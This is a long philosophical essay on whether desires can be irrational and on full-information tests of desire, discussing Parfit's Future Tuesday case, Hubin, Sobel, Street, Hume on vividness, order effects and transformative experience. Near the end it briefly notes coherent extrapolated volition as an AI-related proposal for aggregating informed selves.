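Parfit uses Martin to argue for a new version of what he calls the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons depend on her aims when she acts. The Instrumental version bases those reasons on her actual desires, and the Deliberative version bases them on the desires she would have if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly, without distorting influences. Parfit prefers a Critical version, on which some desires are intrinsically irrational and give no good reason for acting. Its defenders may add that rationality requires certain desires, such as a concern for other people's needs. A set of desires can also be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

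A Deliberative theorist might say that this change is unnecessary, because nobody who knew the facts and was thinking clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit asks what "thinking clearly" means here. If it rules out Martin's preference by definition, the theorist must already have decided which preferences are irrational, which concedes Parfit's point. If the theorist is predicting that Martin would lose his preference if he thought clearly, it is hard to know whether that is true.

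Parfit adds that the prediction would not be enough even if it were true. If some desires are intrinsically irrational, a complete theory of rationality should include that fact, whether or not clear thinkers ever have such desires. Suppose that nobody who had slept well believed that the earth was flat. This would not explain what is wrong with the belief. Similarly, if clear thinking always cured people like Martin of their indifference, we still would not know why it is irrational.

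In the blog post *Reflecting on Irrational Desires* (2007), Chappell calls this argument bizarre. He thinks a desire is rational because it would survive ideal reflection, so if we cannot predict which desires would survive, we do not yet know which are rational. He complains that Parfit wants an explicit list of good and bad desires, something like the Ten Commandments, when a theory of rationality should give us a method of inquiry.

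Parfit could accept the method and still ask why it gives the right answer. As with Piper's two readings of Mill, the question is whether surviving reflection makes a desire rational or only helps us recognize that it is. The result also depends on what Martin may reflect on. Reflection might well change his mind if he may ask whether the day of the week makes a pain matter less, but if he may only take in more facts about calendars and surgery, he has nothing left to reflect on.

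Parfit later moved away from the Critical theory. In 1984 he still allowed that many reasons depend on desires, so someone with no wish to know what caused the First World War might have no reason to read a book about it. By 2001, in *Rationality and Reasons*, he held that desires themselves provide no reasons at all.

### Arbitrary relative to which standard?

Hubin objects that a thing can be arbitrary only relative to some standard. From a moral point of view, it may be arbitrary for me to care more about a pain because it is mine and not yours, but from a prudential point of view it is not. Martin's line between Tuesday and Wednesday is arbitrary from a prudential point of view, but not from the point of view of his own concerns, since that is where his concern stops.

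To establish that Martin is irrational, Parfit would have to show that rationality requires everyone to accept some standard that Martin violates. Hubin asks how Parfit could justify such a standard. If Parfit says the standard is not arbitrary, we can ask from what point of view. Even if Martin's indifference were arbitrary from every point of view except his own, rationality might still not require anyone to adopt any of those points of view.

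Hubin also thinks it is unfair to demand that Martin give a reason for his indifference. If Martin could give one, his indifference would depend on a belief and another desire, so it would not be basic. Hubin thinks nobody has reasons for basic desires, and that we should make sure we can give reasons for ours before we ask Martin for his.

Someone on Parfit's side will say that we can. If Edith dreads an operation on Tuesday as much as one on Wednesday, she can explain that both would be agony, which seems to count in favour of avoiding them in a way that the day of the week does not. Hubin would answer that she is only asserting a standard. Parfit's principle is that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and Hubin calls this a "bald assertion". He has a point, because Parfit supports the principle mainly with examples.

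But Hubin's question is also a problem for his own side. He thinks the gambler who bets on red is irrational, without first asking whether the gambler approves of the standard he violates. Sobel (2011), who defends subjectivism, accepts this in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. He says that the principle that a person's desires give her reasons does not itself depend on her approval. If it did, the theory would be false of anyone who withheld approval. So both sides need at least one standard that applies to people whether or not they approve of it. Parfit has not proved that his is such a standard, but Hubin cannot reject it merely because Martin does not share it.

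### Can a consistent agent ignore Tuesdays?

Sharon Street defends people like Martin in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She distinguishes two ways of imagining the case, as Chappell explains in another post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In Parfit's version, Martin's preferences change at midnight, so he is content with his appointment on Monday but wants to escape on Tuesday. Street points out that this puts him in conflict with himself. Before Tuesday he may plot to make sure the operation goes ahead, and on Tuesday he will do what he can to stop it. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body for a day. Some of our horror at his choice may therefore be moral, because he seems to be inflicting pain on somebody who does not consent.

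Street also describes an agent, Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he is having it. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he regularly goes through periods of detachment that happen to fall on Tuesdays, much like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. When we imagine Indy in detail, he is very strange but no longer obviously irrational. He does not seem to suffer in the ordinary way on Tuesdays, so it makes sense for him to schedule his operations then.

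Chappell replies that Indy does not really care what day it is. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain, so his preference may depend on how pain affects him rather than on its date. To separate the two, Chappell imagines offering Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a machine would make him experience the suffering fully, if necessary by making him believe that it was Wednesday, so that he could not detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

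This shows that Indy seems sane largely because he is comfortable. It is weaker evidence that he would be irrational if he chose the machine on Tuesday, because Chappell relies on our intuition at that point. Street's subtitle is "Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and the Contingency of What Matters", and anyone who agrees with her that what matters is contingent can say that an agent who coherently chooses the machine is just extremely unlike us, though they would have to say this about someone who will be screaming.

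### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gives a simpler argument that does not depend on the calendar. He supposes that he knows some future event will cause him agony, and that even after ideal deliberation he has no desire to avoid it. The subjective theories he is attacking imply that he then has no reason to avoid it. Parfit argues that he clearly does have a reason, so those theories are false.

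Critics of subjectivism more often complain that it gives people who do not care about morality no reason to be moral. Sobel observes that many subjectivists are willing to accept that result. It is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

Parfit argues that a person could have no desire to avoid future agony. Nothing would be agony unless the person strongly wanted it to stop, but he says this is true only of present agony. Agony involves intensely disliking a sensation, and nobody can dislike a sensation in this way before having it. A person can want beforehand not to be in such a state later, but she may lack this desire. The subjectivists he has in mind can't appeal to what she will want when the agony comes, because on their theories only her present desires, or the desires she would have now after deliberation, give her reasons.

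Sidgwick wrote of pain that people foresee but do not "fore-feel". Sobel thinks that most actual people would stop being indifferent to future agony if their information included an accurate impression of what it will be like. But he grants that some possible agents might remain indifferent even then, and that a general theory of reasons has to cover agents who are not human.

Sobel therefore proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. On Tuesday, Martin will want the pain to stop, and subjectivists can agree that he will then have a reason to stop it. By Sobel's principle, he already has a reason on Saturday not to book the operation.

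Parfit might object that this principle prescribes what people should care about, which subjectivists are not supposed to do. Sobel replies that the principle gives no guidance until someone cares about something, no matter what that is. He compares it to the ban on preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which subjectivists have always accepted even though it also restricts the outcome of deliberation. If Parfit still wants to call the resulting view objectivism, Sobel is happy to give up the subjectivist label.

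This is a good reply to the agony argument, but the principle may also give people reasons they don't have. Sobel mentions someone who is not vicious now but knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. The principle seems to give him a reason to start collecting the equipment today. Sobel sets such cases aside as difficult. They are easy for Parfit, who holds that agony is worth avoiding and torturing people is not worth doing. A subjectivist could say instead that future desires count only if they do not conflict with a person's present values. But then someone who despised the person he was going to become might have no reason to spare his future self agony, and Parfit's argument would apply again.

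Michael Smith tries to answer Parfit without a special principle about the future. He first argued that someone like Martin makes an arbitrary distinction, which leaves his desires less coherent and unified than ours. Parfit replied that a preference is arbitrary only when no facts about the things preferred give us a reason to have it. So to call Martin's preference arbitrary, Smith must appeal to the kind of reason that subjectivists deny.

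Smith offers a different argument in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*. A rational agent can form beliefs for reasons and can realize her desires. These capacities may conflict, as when wishful thinking makes her believe what she would like to be true. Smith suggests that they fit together fully only if she has a dominant desire not to interfere with their exercise, now or later, and another to make sure that she still has them. Since agony would undermine both capacities, a fully rational agent would want to avoid it. Parfit had said that subjectivists may require people to deliberate in certain ways but may not require them to reach any particular aim. Smith answers that a requirement can follow from a theory without being one of its starting points.

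Smith admits that he has not given all the arguments he needs, and one step looks especially doubtful. He says that the dominant desires must also concern other people's capacities, but it is not clear why a person's psychology would be incoherent if she cared only about her own capacities. He also seems to focus on the wrong feature of agony, which is that it interrupts reasoning. An hour under anaesthetic interrupts reasoning at least as thoroughly as an hour of agony, yet nobody dreads it in the same way. And Martin would choose a bad toothache on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Many people can think well with a toothache, so Smith's argument does not show that this preference is irrational, although Parfit would find it just as arbitrary.

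### Is wanting a saucer of mud unintelligible?

Edith's desire for a saucer of mud harms nobody, but some philosophers have found it more puzzling than a desire for something dangerous. Richard Norman, whom Hubin quotes, holds that wanting *just* a saucer of mud is unintelligible, and he is willing to call such a desire irrational. We can make sense of it only if Edith says what is desirable about the mud, for instance that she enjoys the smell. Norman concludes that the smell then gives her a reason to get the mud, and that her wanting it plays no part in the explanation.

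Hubin answers that people may mean several things when they call a desire unintelligible, and none of them shows that Edith has no reason to fetch the mud. They may mean that we do not know exactly what she wants. If she believes that owning a saucer of mud is an honour, she presumably wants to own one, but if she thinks that holding one keeps poltergeists away, she wants to hold one and need not care who owns it. Asking what the mud is for can help us find out, but she could also just tell us that she wants to keep this saucer with her always.

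We might still be unable to imagine wanting what Edith wants. If the mud came from land her family had lost, we could sympathize. Without a story like that, we do not really understand her, but we can still understand that fetching the mud would satisfy her desire. We may also not know what caused her desire. Hubin points out that we can understand a belief without knowing its cause, and he thinks the same is true of a desire.

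Finally, the complaint may be that Edith can give no further reason for wanting mud. Hubin agrees, but says nobody can give a further reason for wanting to avoid pain either. Human biology explains why almost everyone wants to avoid pain, and nothing comparable explains a desire for mud, but explaining why a desire is common does not justify it.

Hubin seems right that we should not confuse failing to understand a person with finding a fault in her desire. His comparison with pain is less convincing, because "it hurts" sounds like a complete explanation of why someone wants to avoid something, while "it's mud" does not sound like an explanation of why someone wants something. Hubin would say this is because we are all averse to pain, and Parfit would say it is because pain is worth avoiding.

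Parfit is more tolerant of odd desires than Norman is. In a case he takes from Thomas Nagel, someone suddenly wants there to be parsley on the moon, just because he likes the idea, and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent whim and says it is not irrational. He might say something similar about Edith if she simply likes the idea of mud in a saucer. He thinks there may be few actual desires for things that are in no respect worth wanting. One may be the urge some people feel to jump off a precipice, if they neither wish to die nor long to soar through the air. Martin is a better example for Parfit's purposes, because he prefers something that is worth avoiding.

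### Do evaluative facts count as information?

Martin knows that the operation would hurt more on Tuesday than on Wednesday. According to Parfit, this ordinary fact gives him a reason to choose Wednesday. But Martin may not know that it gives him a reason. If this too is a fact, as Parfit believes, then Martin could know every ordinary fact and still not know all the facts.

A reader who commented on Chappell's *Reflecting on Irrational Desires* suggested that the real difference between the two theories is which facts they allow. Deliberative theorists such as Railton give the agent only non-evaluative information, while the Critical theory also lets people appeal to evaluative facts when they criticize a desire. Chappell doubted that Parfit meant this, because the Deliberative theory also requires clear thinking, and someone with an irrational desire must in some sense be thinking unclearly.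 Either way, a judgment about what is worth wanting is part of the test, either in the information or in the standard for clear thinking.

Martin lacks a fact that science could not supply. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, describes truths about reasons as neither natural nor empirical, and compares them to the truths of logic and mathematics. Arithmetic can be true, he says, even if numbers do not exist in the way physical objects do. Brandt counted as available information only what the science of the day could establish, which would exclude truths of this kind.

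Subjectivists can accept that some things are desirable. Hubin agrees that things can be morally, aesthetically or even militarily desirable, but he does not think rationality requires everyone to care about any of these standards. Smith defines the desirable as what a fully informed and rational agent would want. The information we give this agent at the start therefore cannot include facts about what is desirable, because she would then have to know the result of the test before taking it.

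Telling Martin an evaluative fact might not change his preference either. He could agree that pain on Tuesday is just as much worth avoiding as any other pain and still not mind the prospect. Smith quotes a definition from T. M. Scanlon that deals with this problem. Scanlon counts desires among the attitudes that would "extinguish" in an ideally rational person who judged that reasons did not support them. So if Martin knew the truth about his reasons and were ideally rational in Scanlon's sense, his preference for Tuesday would disappear.

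By then, however, the test is much less attractive, because we have to know whether pain matters less on a Tuesday before we can decide what to tell Martin. Once we know that, we can criticize his preference without imagining him fully informed. The test would still rely on facts alone if Parfit is right that there are facts about what is worth wanting, whatever anyone wants. If there are no such facts, Martin was already fully informed when he booked his operation.

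## Whether a desire must be tested by vivid experience or by knowledge alone

Philosophers who exclude evaluative facts from the test usually still require more than true beliefs about the non-evaluative facts. Brandt, Railton and Lewis all require the person to imagine those facts fully, because a smoker can believe the statistics on lung cancer and still light a cigarette.

A week on a cancer ward might end a smoker's desire to smoke, but it is less clear what the week would add to the statistics she already knew. She might learn what the disease is like. Or she might learn nothing new, and what she already knew would only affect her more strongly. Defenders of a full-information test need the first explanation, because the test is supposed to show what she would want if she knew more, and many things can put a person off smoking without informing her of anything.

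### Lively ideas and strong passions

In a section of the *Treatise* on the influence of the imagination on the passions, Hume claims that our passions become more violent when our ideas of good or evil become livelier. A pleasure we have tasted affects us more than one we admit is better but know nothing about, because we can form a definite idea only of the first. A pleasure we enjoyed recently moves us more than one we have half forgotten. We may also accept that something is valuable but feel almost nothing about it until an orator describes it well.

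Hume's longest example comes from Greek history. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a very useful plan but had to keep it secret. They sent Aristides, whom they trusted, to hear it. The plan was to burn the ships of the other Greek states in a nearby harbour. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected it. A historian had praised them for this, but Hume was less impressed because they knew the advantage only in general terms. He thought the details would have tempted them much more.

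If he is right, vivid information about the plan would have made the Athenians more likely to commit a crime. Brandt could reply that they should have pictured the ruined Greeks as vividly as their own new empire. That seems fair, but the result of the test would then depend on the balance between the two pictures as well as on how vivid they are.

Sinhababu has turned these remarks into a general principle, which Miyazono (2018) examines in *Vivid Representations and Their Effects*. The principle is that a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly the person perceives or imagines things she associates with its object. For example, gruesome pictures of a disease make Sinhababu keener to get vaccinated. He also uses the principle to explain why he wastes his evenings on Facebook. At noon, neither his book nor Facebook is vivid to him, and he plans to work on the book that night. In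 the evening, he sees Facebook on the screen and gives in.

As in the case of Howard and his injections, Sinhababu thinks that vividness amplifies the *effects* of a desire without changing its strength, so his stronger desire all evening is still to write. This causes trouble for Brandt, who wants both sides to be equally vivid. Suppose that Edith's desire for a long life has a strength of 5 and her desire for a cigarette a strength of 3. If pictures of the ward double the effects of the first, she acts as if the desires stood at 10 and 3. If the smell of tobacco triples the effects of the second, she acts as if they stood at 5 and 9. Doubling both gives 10 and 6, but she would then choose as she would have at 5 and 3, when neither was vivid. So if vividness only amplifies, it distorts her choice when it is unequal and makes no difference when it is equal.

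Amplification would not extinguish her desire to smoke either, since that desire has a strength of 3 throughout. Brandt would have to rely on the slower process in which repeated picturing changes what she associates with smoking.

Miyazono questions whether a desire's effects can change like this while its strength stays the same. Many philosophers define mental states by what they cause, so for them a strong desire is simply one with strong effects. Sinhababu compares desires to runners. Usain Bolt is faster than the philosopher Jerry Fodor even when Bolt is asleep. But Miyazono points out that desires do seem to weaken temporarily, as a desire for beer does after three or four pints. If vividness also changes a desire's strength temporarily, a test at the most vivid moment may reveal only what Edith wants at that moment.

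Sinhababu offers examples of vividness more than a definition, and Miyazono considers several possibilities for what it is. Vividness may be what makes seeing something more forceful than imagining it, although Sinhababu may allow that some imaginings are as vivid as perceptions. It may be a matter of detail, as the story of Themistocles suggests. But the book manuscript is as particular as Facebook, and nobody can clearly picture a particular thousand-sided figure. Or it may be what neuroscientists call incentive salience, which makes a thing attract an animal's attention and makes the animal work to get it.

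If vividness is detail, a vivid test is just a more thorough test of knowledge, since detail is a kind of information. But if vividness is salience, the test requires something other than information, since an advertisement can make a cigarette more salient to Edith without telling her anything about it.

A vivid image can affect someone even when what it depicts isn't real. Nanay (2023), in *Mental Imagery*, repeats Henri Cartier-Bresson's story of how, during the Second World War, the photographer spent weeks hiding in a shed in the German countryside, surrounded by mountains and fearing for his life. One day he visualized the ocean behind the mountains, and this transformed his experience of them and of his whole situation. This fiction seems to have had a great deal of influence on his passions, though Hume thought mere fictions were too weak to have much.

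### Learning what something is like

Sobel thinks the point of idealizing a person is to give her an accurate forecast of what her options would be like, and he treats how an option would feel as a fact about it. Sidgwick had likewise wanted the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual". A person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it may have no desire for it. She is missing a fact about pineapple, namely how it tastes, even if she believes nothing false about it.

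The philosopher David Enoch asks why someone who thinks our desires make things good for us would want to improve those desires first. He compares this to changing the battery in a watch, which makes sense only because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If what is good for us depends on our desires, there seems to be no independent fact for them to get wrong. Sobel replies that an idealized person does have an independent fact to get right, namely what the option would be like. If a desire would not survive an accurate impression of its object, it was in a sense a desire for something else, the object as the person had falsely imagined it.

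Sobel's argument is a good reason to ask for more than statistics, but it also limits how much vividness the test should require. A nurse who smokes and has worked on a cancer ward for ten years knows what the disease is like about as well as anyone can who has not had it. A film about lung cancer may make her throw away her cigarettes tonight, but it only reminds her of what she already knows. If she buys another packet on Thursday, the argument gives us no reason to trust tonight's desire to quit over Thursday's desire to smoke.

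It is often hard to tell whether an experience has informed someone or only swayed them. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives. He is inclined to buy a grand piano instead, but would donate the money if he imagined those lives more vividly. Most readers will feel that imagining them this way would help Denny understand something.

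Carlsmith also imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it showed her something she had missed. In a similar case, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to see that bliss as the highest good. They may have discovered how good the experience is, or they may have become addicted.

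Persuasion might be suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could convince Edith of anything has given her no reason to believe him. But Carlsmith notes that people grow attached to their home towns in much this way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The novel also passes this test, because its effect depends on its content.

### The same fact in different media

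Velleman objects to Brandt that the same fact can be represented in many ways, each of which may affect a person's desires differently. Suppose Edith can learn how much smoking shortens lives from a table of death rates, a graph, or a photograph of one man's last Christmas, all of them accurate. The table does not move her, the graph alarms her, and the photograph makes her so sad that she wants a cigarette. Brandt asks what she would want after representing the fact, but this question has no answer until someone chooses a representation.

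The phrase "ideally vivid" does not settle whether to use the graph or the photograph, because the graph is vivid about how many people die and the photograph is vivid about one death. The facts do not settle it either, since they are the same in both cases. The photograph may be better because it shows what really matters about dying early, but that is just the sort of judgment Brandt wanted to keep out of the procedure.

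Brandt could tell Edith to use every medium, but she would still need to know how long to spend on each. An hour of photographs followed by a minute of graphs might not have the same result as the reverse.

People also differ in how vividly they can picture something when asked. Nanay reports that some people have no mental imagery, while others have very vivid imagery. Hume observed that lively passions usually accompany a lively imagination, and that the force of a passion depends on the person's temper as well as on the object. Edith could visit the ward if she cannot picture it, but a full-information test also covers futures that may never happen, which nobody can visit.

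In a 1995 article, Don Loeb argues that a person's final desires may depend on how she receives the information. If so, there may be no single set of desires she would have if fully informed. This difficulty is more general than the one about media, because it would remain even if everyone agreed to use only photographs.

### Two orders of exposure

Suppose Nadia has a faint desire to be an emergency department nurse. She does not want the job for the money or to please anyone. To test this desire, she spends one month in the department, where people arrive bleeding and screaming, and another month with former patients who have recovered. Both experiences are fully vivid, and nobody tells her anything false.

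Suppose she meets the former patients first. A bus driver tells her about the night he nearly died, and she watches him lift his daughter onto his shoulders. When she then goes to the department, she sees each badly injured person as someone who may one day recover as he did. The month is hard, but by the end of it she wants the job more than she has ever wanted anything.

Now suppose she starts work in the department. On her second night, a boy of her brother's age dies in front of her. She comes to dread the corridor and the smell of disinfectant. A month later the bus driver lifts his daughter, and Nadia notices his scar and thinks of the corridor. She is very glad he is alive, but she never wants to work in the department again.

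She meets the same people in both cases and ends up knowing the same facts about them. She has also seen for herself what the work is like and what it achieves. Yet her informed desire is to take the job in one case and to stay away in the other.

For example, suppose her original desire has a strength of 1, the former patients can raise it by up to 6 points, and the department can lower it by up to 6. If each month always had its full effect, she would end at 1 in either order. But suppose the second month has only half its full effect, because she sees it in the light of the first. If she meets the patients first, she ends at 1 + 6 − 3 = 4. If she starts in the department, she ends at 1 − 6 + 3 = −2, which is an aversion.

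Brandt would tell her to repeat both experiences, but repetition might not help. Hume says that things affect us most when they are new and less as they are repeated. If she keeps alternating and each further month has half the effect of the one before, her desire settles at 5 in the first case and at −3 in the second, and more repetition will not make the two results agree. If each month instead moves her desire halfway from its current level towards 6 or −6, it ends up alternating between roughly 2 and −2, depending on which experience came last.

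Real people may not work in either of these ways, and experiments are needed to find out how large such effects are. But Nadia's case shows how easily Railton's small steps towards an informed self could lead to different results if taken in a different order.

A cautious defender could say that a desire passes only if it would survive in every order. Nadia's desire then fails, even though it would have grown much stronger if she had met the bus driver first. Her aversion fails for the same reason. We could also accept that full information gives her no definite answer. Many people have two possible careers that would suit them equally well, and a theory that ranked every pair of lives exactly would be suspicious. But neither of Nadia's informed selves regards the job as a close call, since one longs for it and the other cannot bear the thought of it.

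Sobel discusses a way to deal with order effects on a small scale. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester cleans her palate with water between flavours and varies the order, so that the lingering taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. This works because water returns the tongue to nearly its original state. To do the same for Nadia, we would have to make her forget the first month before she began the second.

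### Living every life

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that basing a person's good on her fully informed preferences is unworkable. Part of his argument is a dilemma about how she would learn what her possible lives are like.

If Edith relies on reports, she may learn that a life is exciting or peaceful without learning what is valuable about living it. Her response to a report will also depend on what she cares about now. If she has never enjoyed music, an accurate description of a violinist's life may strike her as an account of endless practice.

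She might instead live each life in turn, remembering the earlier ones. But then she would experience the later lives differently from someone who had lived only one. In Sobel's example, once she has had several first kisses, she can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If several of her possible lives include 1963, the news will shock her only in the first of these.

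Sobel also doubts that it would work for Edith to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so she may misjudge its value. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but if anyone much like Edith would go mad, the person who stays sane may be too unlike Edith to judge on her behalf. Sobel also worries that someone who had known the best lives might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, just as some of us might think we would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury.

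Campbell accepts the version with forgetting and tries to make the final judgment easier. He gives the idealized person a memory so good that she can recall how each moment felt at the time, however she came to regard it later. She then compares the lives two at a time and judges only which felt better. A life scores two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose she cannot tell whether X or Y felt better, or whether Y or Z did, but is sure that X felt better than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, so she gets a ranking even though her judgments are rough.

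If her memory is that good, this does seem to answer the worry about misremembering, but it does so by changing the question. Campbell ranks lives by how satisfying they are from the inside, and he admits that the most satisfying life for someone might be that of a serial killer. He hopes that most people would not want such a life for themselves even if they knew it would be the most satisfying. So his procedure cannot establish what an informed person would want, or whether Edith's desires would survive.

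### Is the informed person still a suitable judge?

Nadia becomes a somewhat different person in two months, and someone who had lived a thousand lives would presumably change far more. Connie Rosati argues that such changes could deprive the informed person of her authority. As Shemmer explains, Rosati thinks that if something is good for Edith, then learning that she would want it under the right conditions should matter to Edith now. But Edith might say that the fully informed person is "not really her". Becoming fully informed may also give that person traits that Edith would find repugnant.

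In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle traces such worries to the intuition that we should not evaluate someone's life by goals completely alien to her own. This intuition is also much of what first made desire-based accounts attractive. Loeb argues that these accounts cannot fully accommodate both the idea that a person's good depends on her desires and the idea that it depends on how well she knows the facts.

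Shemmer gives an example in which something other than information changes what the informed self wants. Someone's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self now wants the actual person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert just because the informed self wants it.

Sobel replies that people often take such advice without feeling alienated. We ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very strange to refuse their advice because we might form desires unlike our present ones. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to what would please the child, even if the child does not want it yet. This reply is convincing for restaurants, and it shows that a desire can be Edith's own even if she would have it only after learning something. But someone who tries butter pecan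 ice cream still has almost all of her other concerns and can use them to judge the result, whereas a religious convert may not.

Rosati does not require the informed person to be the same person as Edith in the ordinary sense. It may be enough if the informed person's point of view addresses the concerns that made Edith want to know more. This condition is sensible and would probably rule out the thousand-life traveller. But it does not help Nadia, who wanted to know what the job was like, because both of her informed selves can tell her that.

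The philosopher L. A. Paul finds a related difficulty in ordinary decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main everyday example is having a child, but she also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it. But you cannot know what it would be like for you, and their enthusiasm may come from preferences they acquired by becoming vampires.

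The first of Paul's two kinds of change, a change in what a person knows, would not be an obstacle to a full-information test if we imagine giving an idealized Edith the knowledge that parents have. The second, a change in what she values, is more serious. If knowing what it is like to love one's child involves loving the child, Edith cannot acquire that knowledge and still judge parenthood by the values of someone without children. Her informed self will approve of having children, but her approval may be an effect of parenthood and not evidence that it suits her.

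People can make reasonable guesses about unfamiliar experiences from familiar ones, so the difficulty of knowing an experience in advance is easy to exaggerate. Someone who has looked after a niece for a month, for example, knows something about being a parent. Such guesses may be enough for her to decide whether to have a child, but they don't settle whether her present values or her later ones should count.

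Paul suggests that a person can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who she will become. This may be a good way to decide, but it does not show whether her earlier desire to remain childless was mistaken, even if she is delighted afterwards.

### Polling several informed selves

Another response, which came out of work on artificial intelligence, is to consult several informed selves instead of one. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what human beings would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of on a list of values its programmers had written. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) noted that the proposal may face Sobel's objections, because working out what humanity would want might first require working out what each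 person would want.

One proposal, based on an idea from Nick Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of a person, say Edith, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote on her options and make trades with one another. Each member lives only one life, so none has to forget one life before experiencing another. If Edith's informed selves at twenty and at sixty disagree, they can settle it through votes and trades.

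However, Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that each member may still overvalue or undervalue what it has missed, because no member has lived the other members' lives. They also recognize that someone must choose the members carefully, because if most of the possible paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a mostly mad parliament. Members who have lived extraordinarily well might still vote that the ordinary Edith would be better off dead.

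In Nadia's parliament, half the members might have met the former patients first and the other half might have started in the department. The vote would be tied, and the members might compromise by sending her to work on a quiet recovery ward, which neither half particularly wants. If the organizers admitted one more member who had started in the department, Nadia would stay away from nursing, even though nothing about nursing had changed and no member had learned anything new.

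Muehlhauser and Williamson can tolerate some of this because they want a practical way to estimate what a person values, not a definition of it. Averaging several watches we don't trust makes sense because there is a correct time to estimate. But Brandt and Railton wanted the informed person's reactions to settle what it is rational for someone to want or what is good for them. If those reactions conflict, and there is no further fact about what Nadia should want, the parliament has nothing to estimate.

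Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have only as much authority as she chooses to give them. On this view, Nadia must decide whether to listen to the self who met the bus driver first or the one who saw the boy die. But she has to choose using her current desires, and she wanted more information because she did not trust those desires.

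## Whether losing a desire under the facts shows that it was irrational

Suppose someone solved the problems of order and medium, so that there was one correct way for Edith to take in the facts about anything she wants. If she took them in that way and lost a desire, Brandt would call that desire irrational. But a fever or a new medicine can also end a desire, and few people would conclude that the desire had been a mistake. Anyone who accepts Brandt's test needs to explain why losing a desire because of facts is different.

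Hubin thinks that a desire is often not irrational even if the person would lose it on learning the facts. Predicting that the desire would disappear does not settle whether it should, and he argues that only whether it should disappear bears on its rationality.

### The stock and the tripe

Hubin imagines a friend who knows little about finance and wants only to make as much money as she can in the stock market. She wants to buy shares in a company called Megamotors because she believes it is a good investment, but Hubin knows the shares are about to crash. It would be perverse, he says, to tell her to buy because *she* thinks the shares are good. She wants to know how to make money, not how to do what she believes will make money. Advising her not to buy takes her aims as they are and corrects her beliefs.

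Suppose an investor wants some shares only to make money and has not heard about a crash. If she heard about it, she would no longer want the shares. According to Hubin, she ought not to buy them because she wants money and the shares will lose it, not because her desire would disappear. If she were so stubborn that she would still want the shares after hearing the news, although money was still all she was after, buying them would be just as foolish.

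Suppose Edith wants tripe for dinner. Tripe is the lining of a cow's stomach, and if she pictured its origin vividly and often enough, she would lose her appetite for it. She wants the tripe because she likes how it tastes, and it will taste just as she expects. Hubin holds that the rationality of such a dinner does not depend on whether the desire for it would survive these thoughts. He adds the example of someone who wants to spend his life with a partner but would lose that desire if he knew every thought she had ever had. If he will never know them, it is hard to see why this should be a reason to leave.

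According to Hubin, a desire can disappear because a person is squeamish or insecure. He sees no reason to expect that learning the facts would cure the squeamishness and leave the desire intact.

The tripe is the better example. A partner's thoughts might include steady contempt, and most people want to be loved, not just to live with someone who behaves lovingly. Such contempt would bear on the man's desire much as the crash bears on the investor's. Hubin therefore has to assume that the partner's thoughts are merely petty or embarrassing, the kind everybody has. The tripe example needs a similar restriction, since someone who cares about cattle might have a reason to be put off by the slaughterhouse. But if Edith is only disgusted, it is hard to see what mistake she made in ordering.

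In Hubin's simplest case, vivid awareness of all the facts relevant to a desire happens to put a person's brain into an electrochemical state that destroys her capacity to desire anything. If thinking hard enough about tea would do this to Edith, her desire for tea would fail Brandt's test, but this would clearly show nothing about whether she should want tea.

The same problem arises when facts would create a desire. Hubin argues that his would-be skydiver already has a reason to jump because she wants pleasure and skydiving would provide it, not because vivid facts would make her want to jump. To test this, he imagines someone who knows that an action would get her something she wants with no downside, but also knows that, because of some neurological oddity, no amount of reflection would make her want to do it. She seems to have the same reason to do it as anyone else would.

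Hubin's examples concern whether a person has a reason to act on a desire while she has it. Brandt could agree that Edith has a reason to eat the tripe and still say that her desire is irrational. He already allowed that an action can be rational "to a first approximation" when the desire behind it is not. But then calling her desire irrational would have no bearing on whether she should eat the tripe, and Brandt wanted the word "irrational" to guide people.

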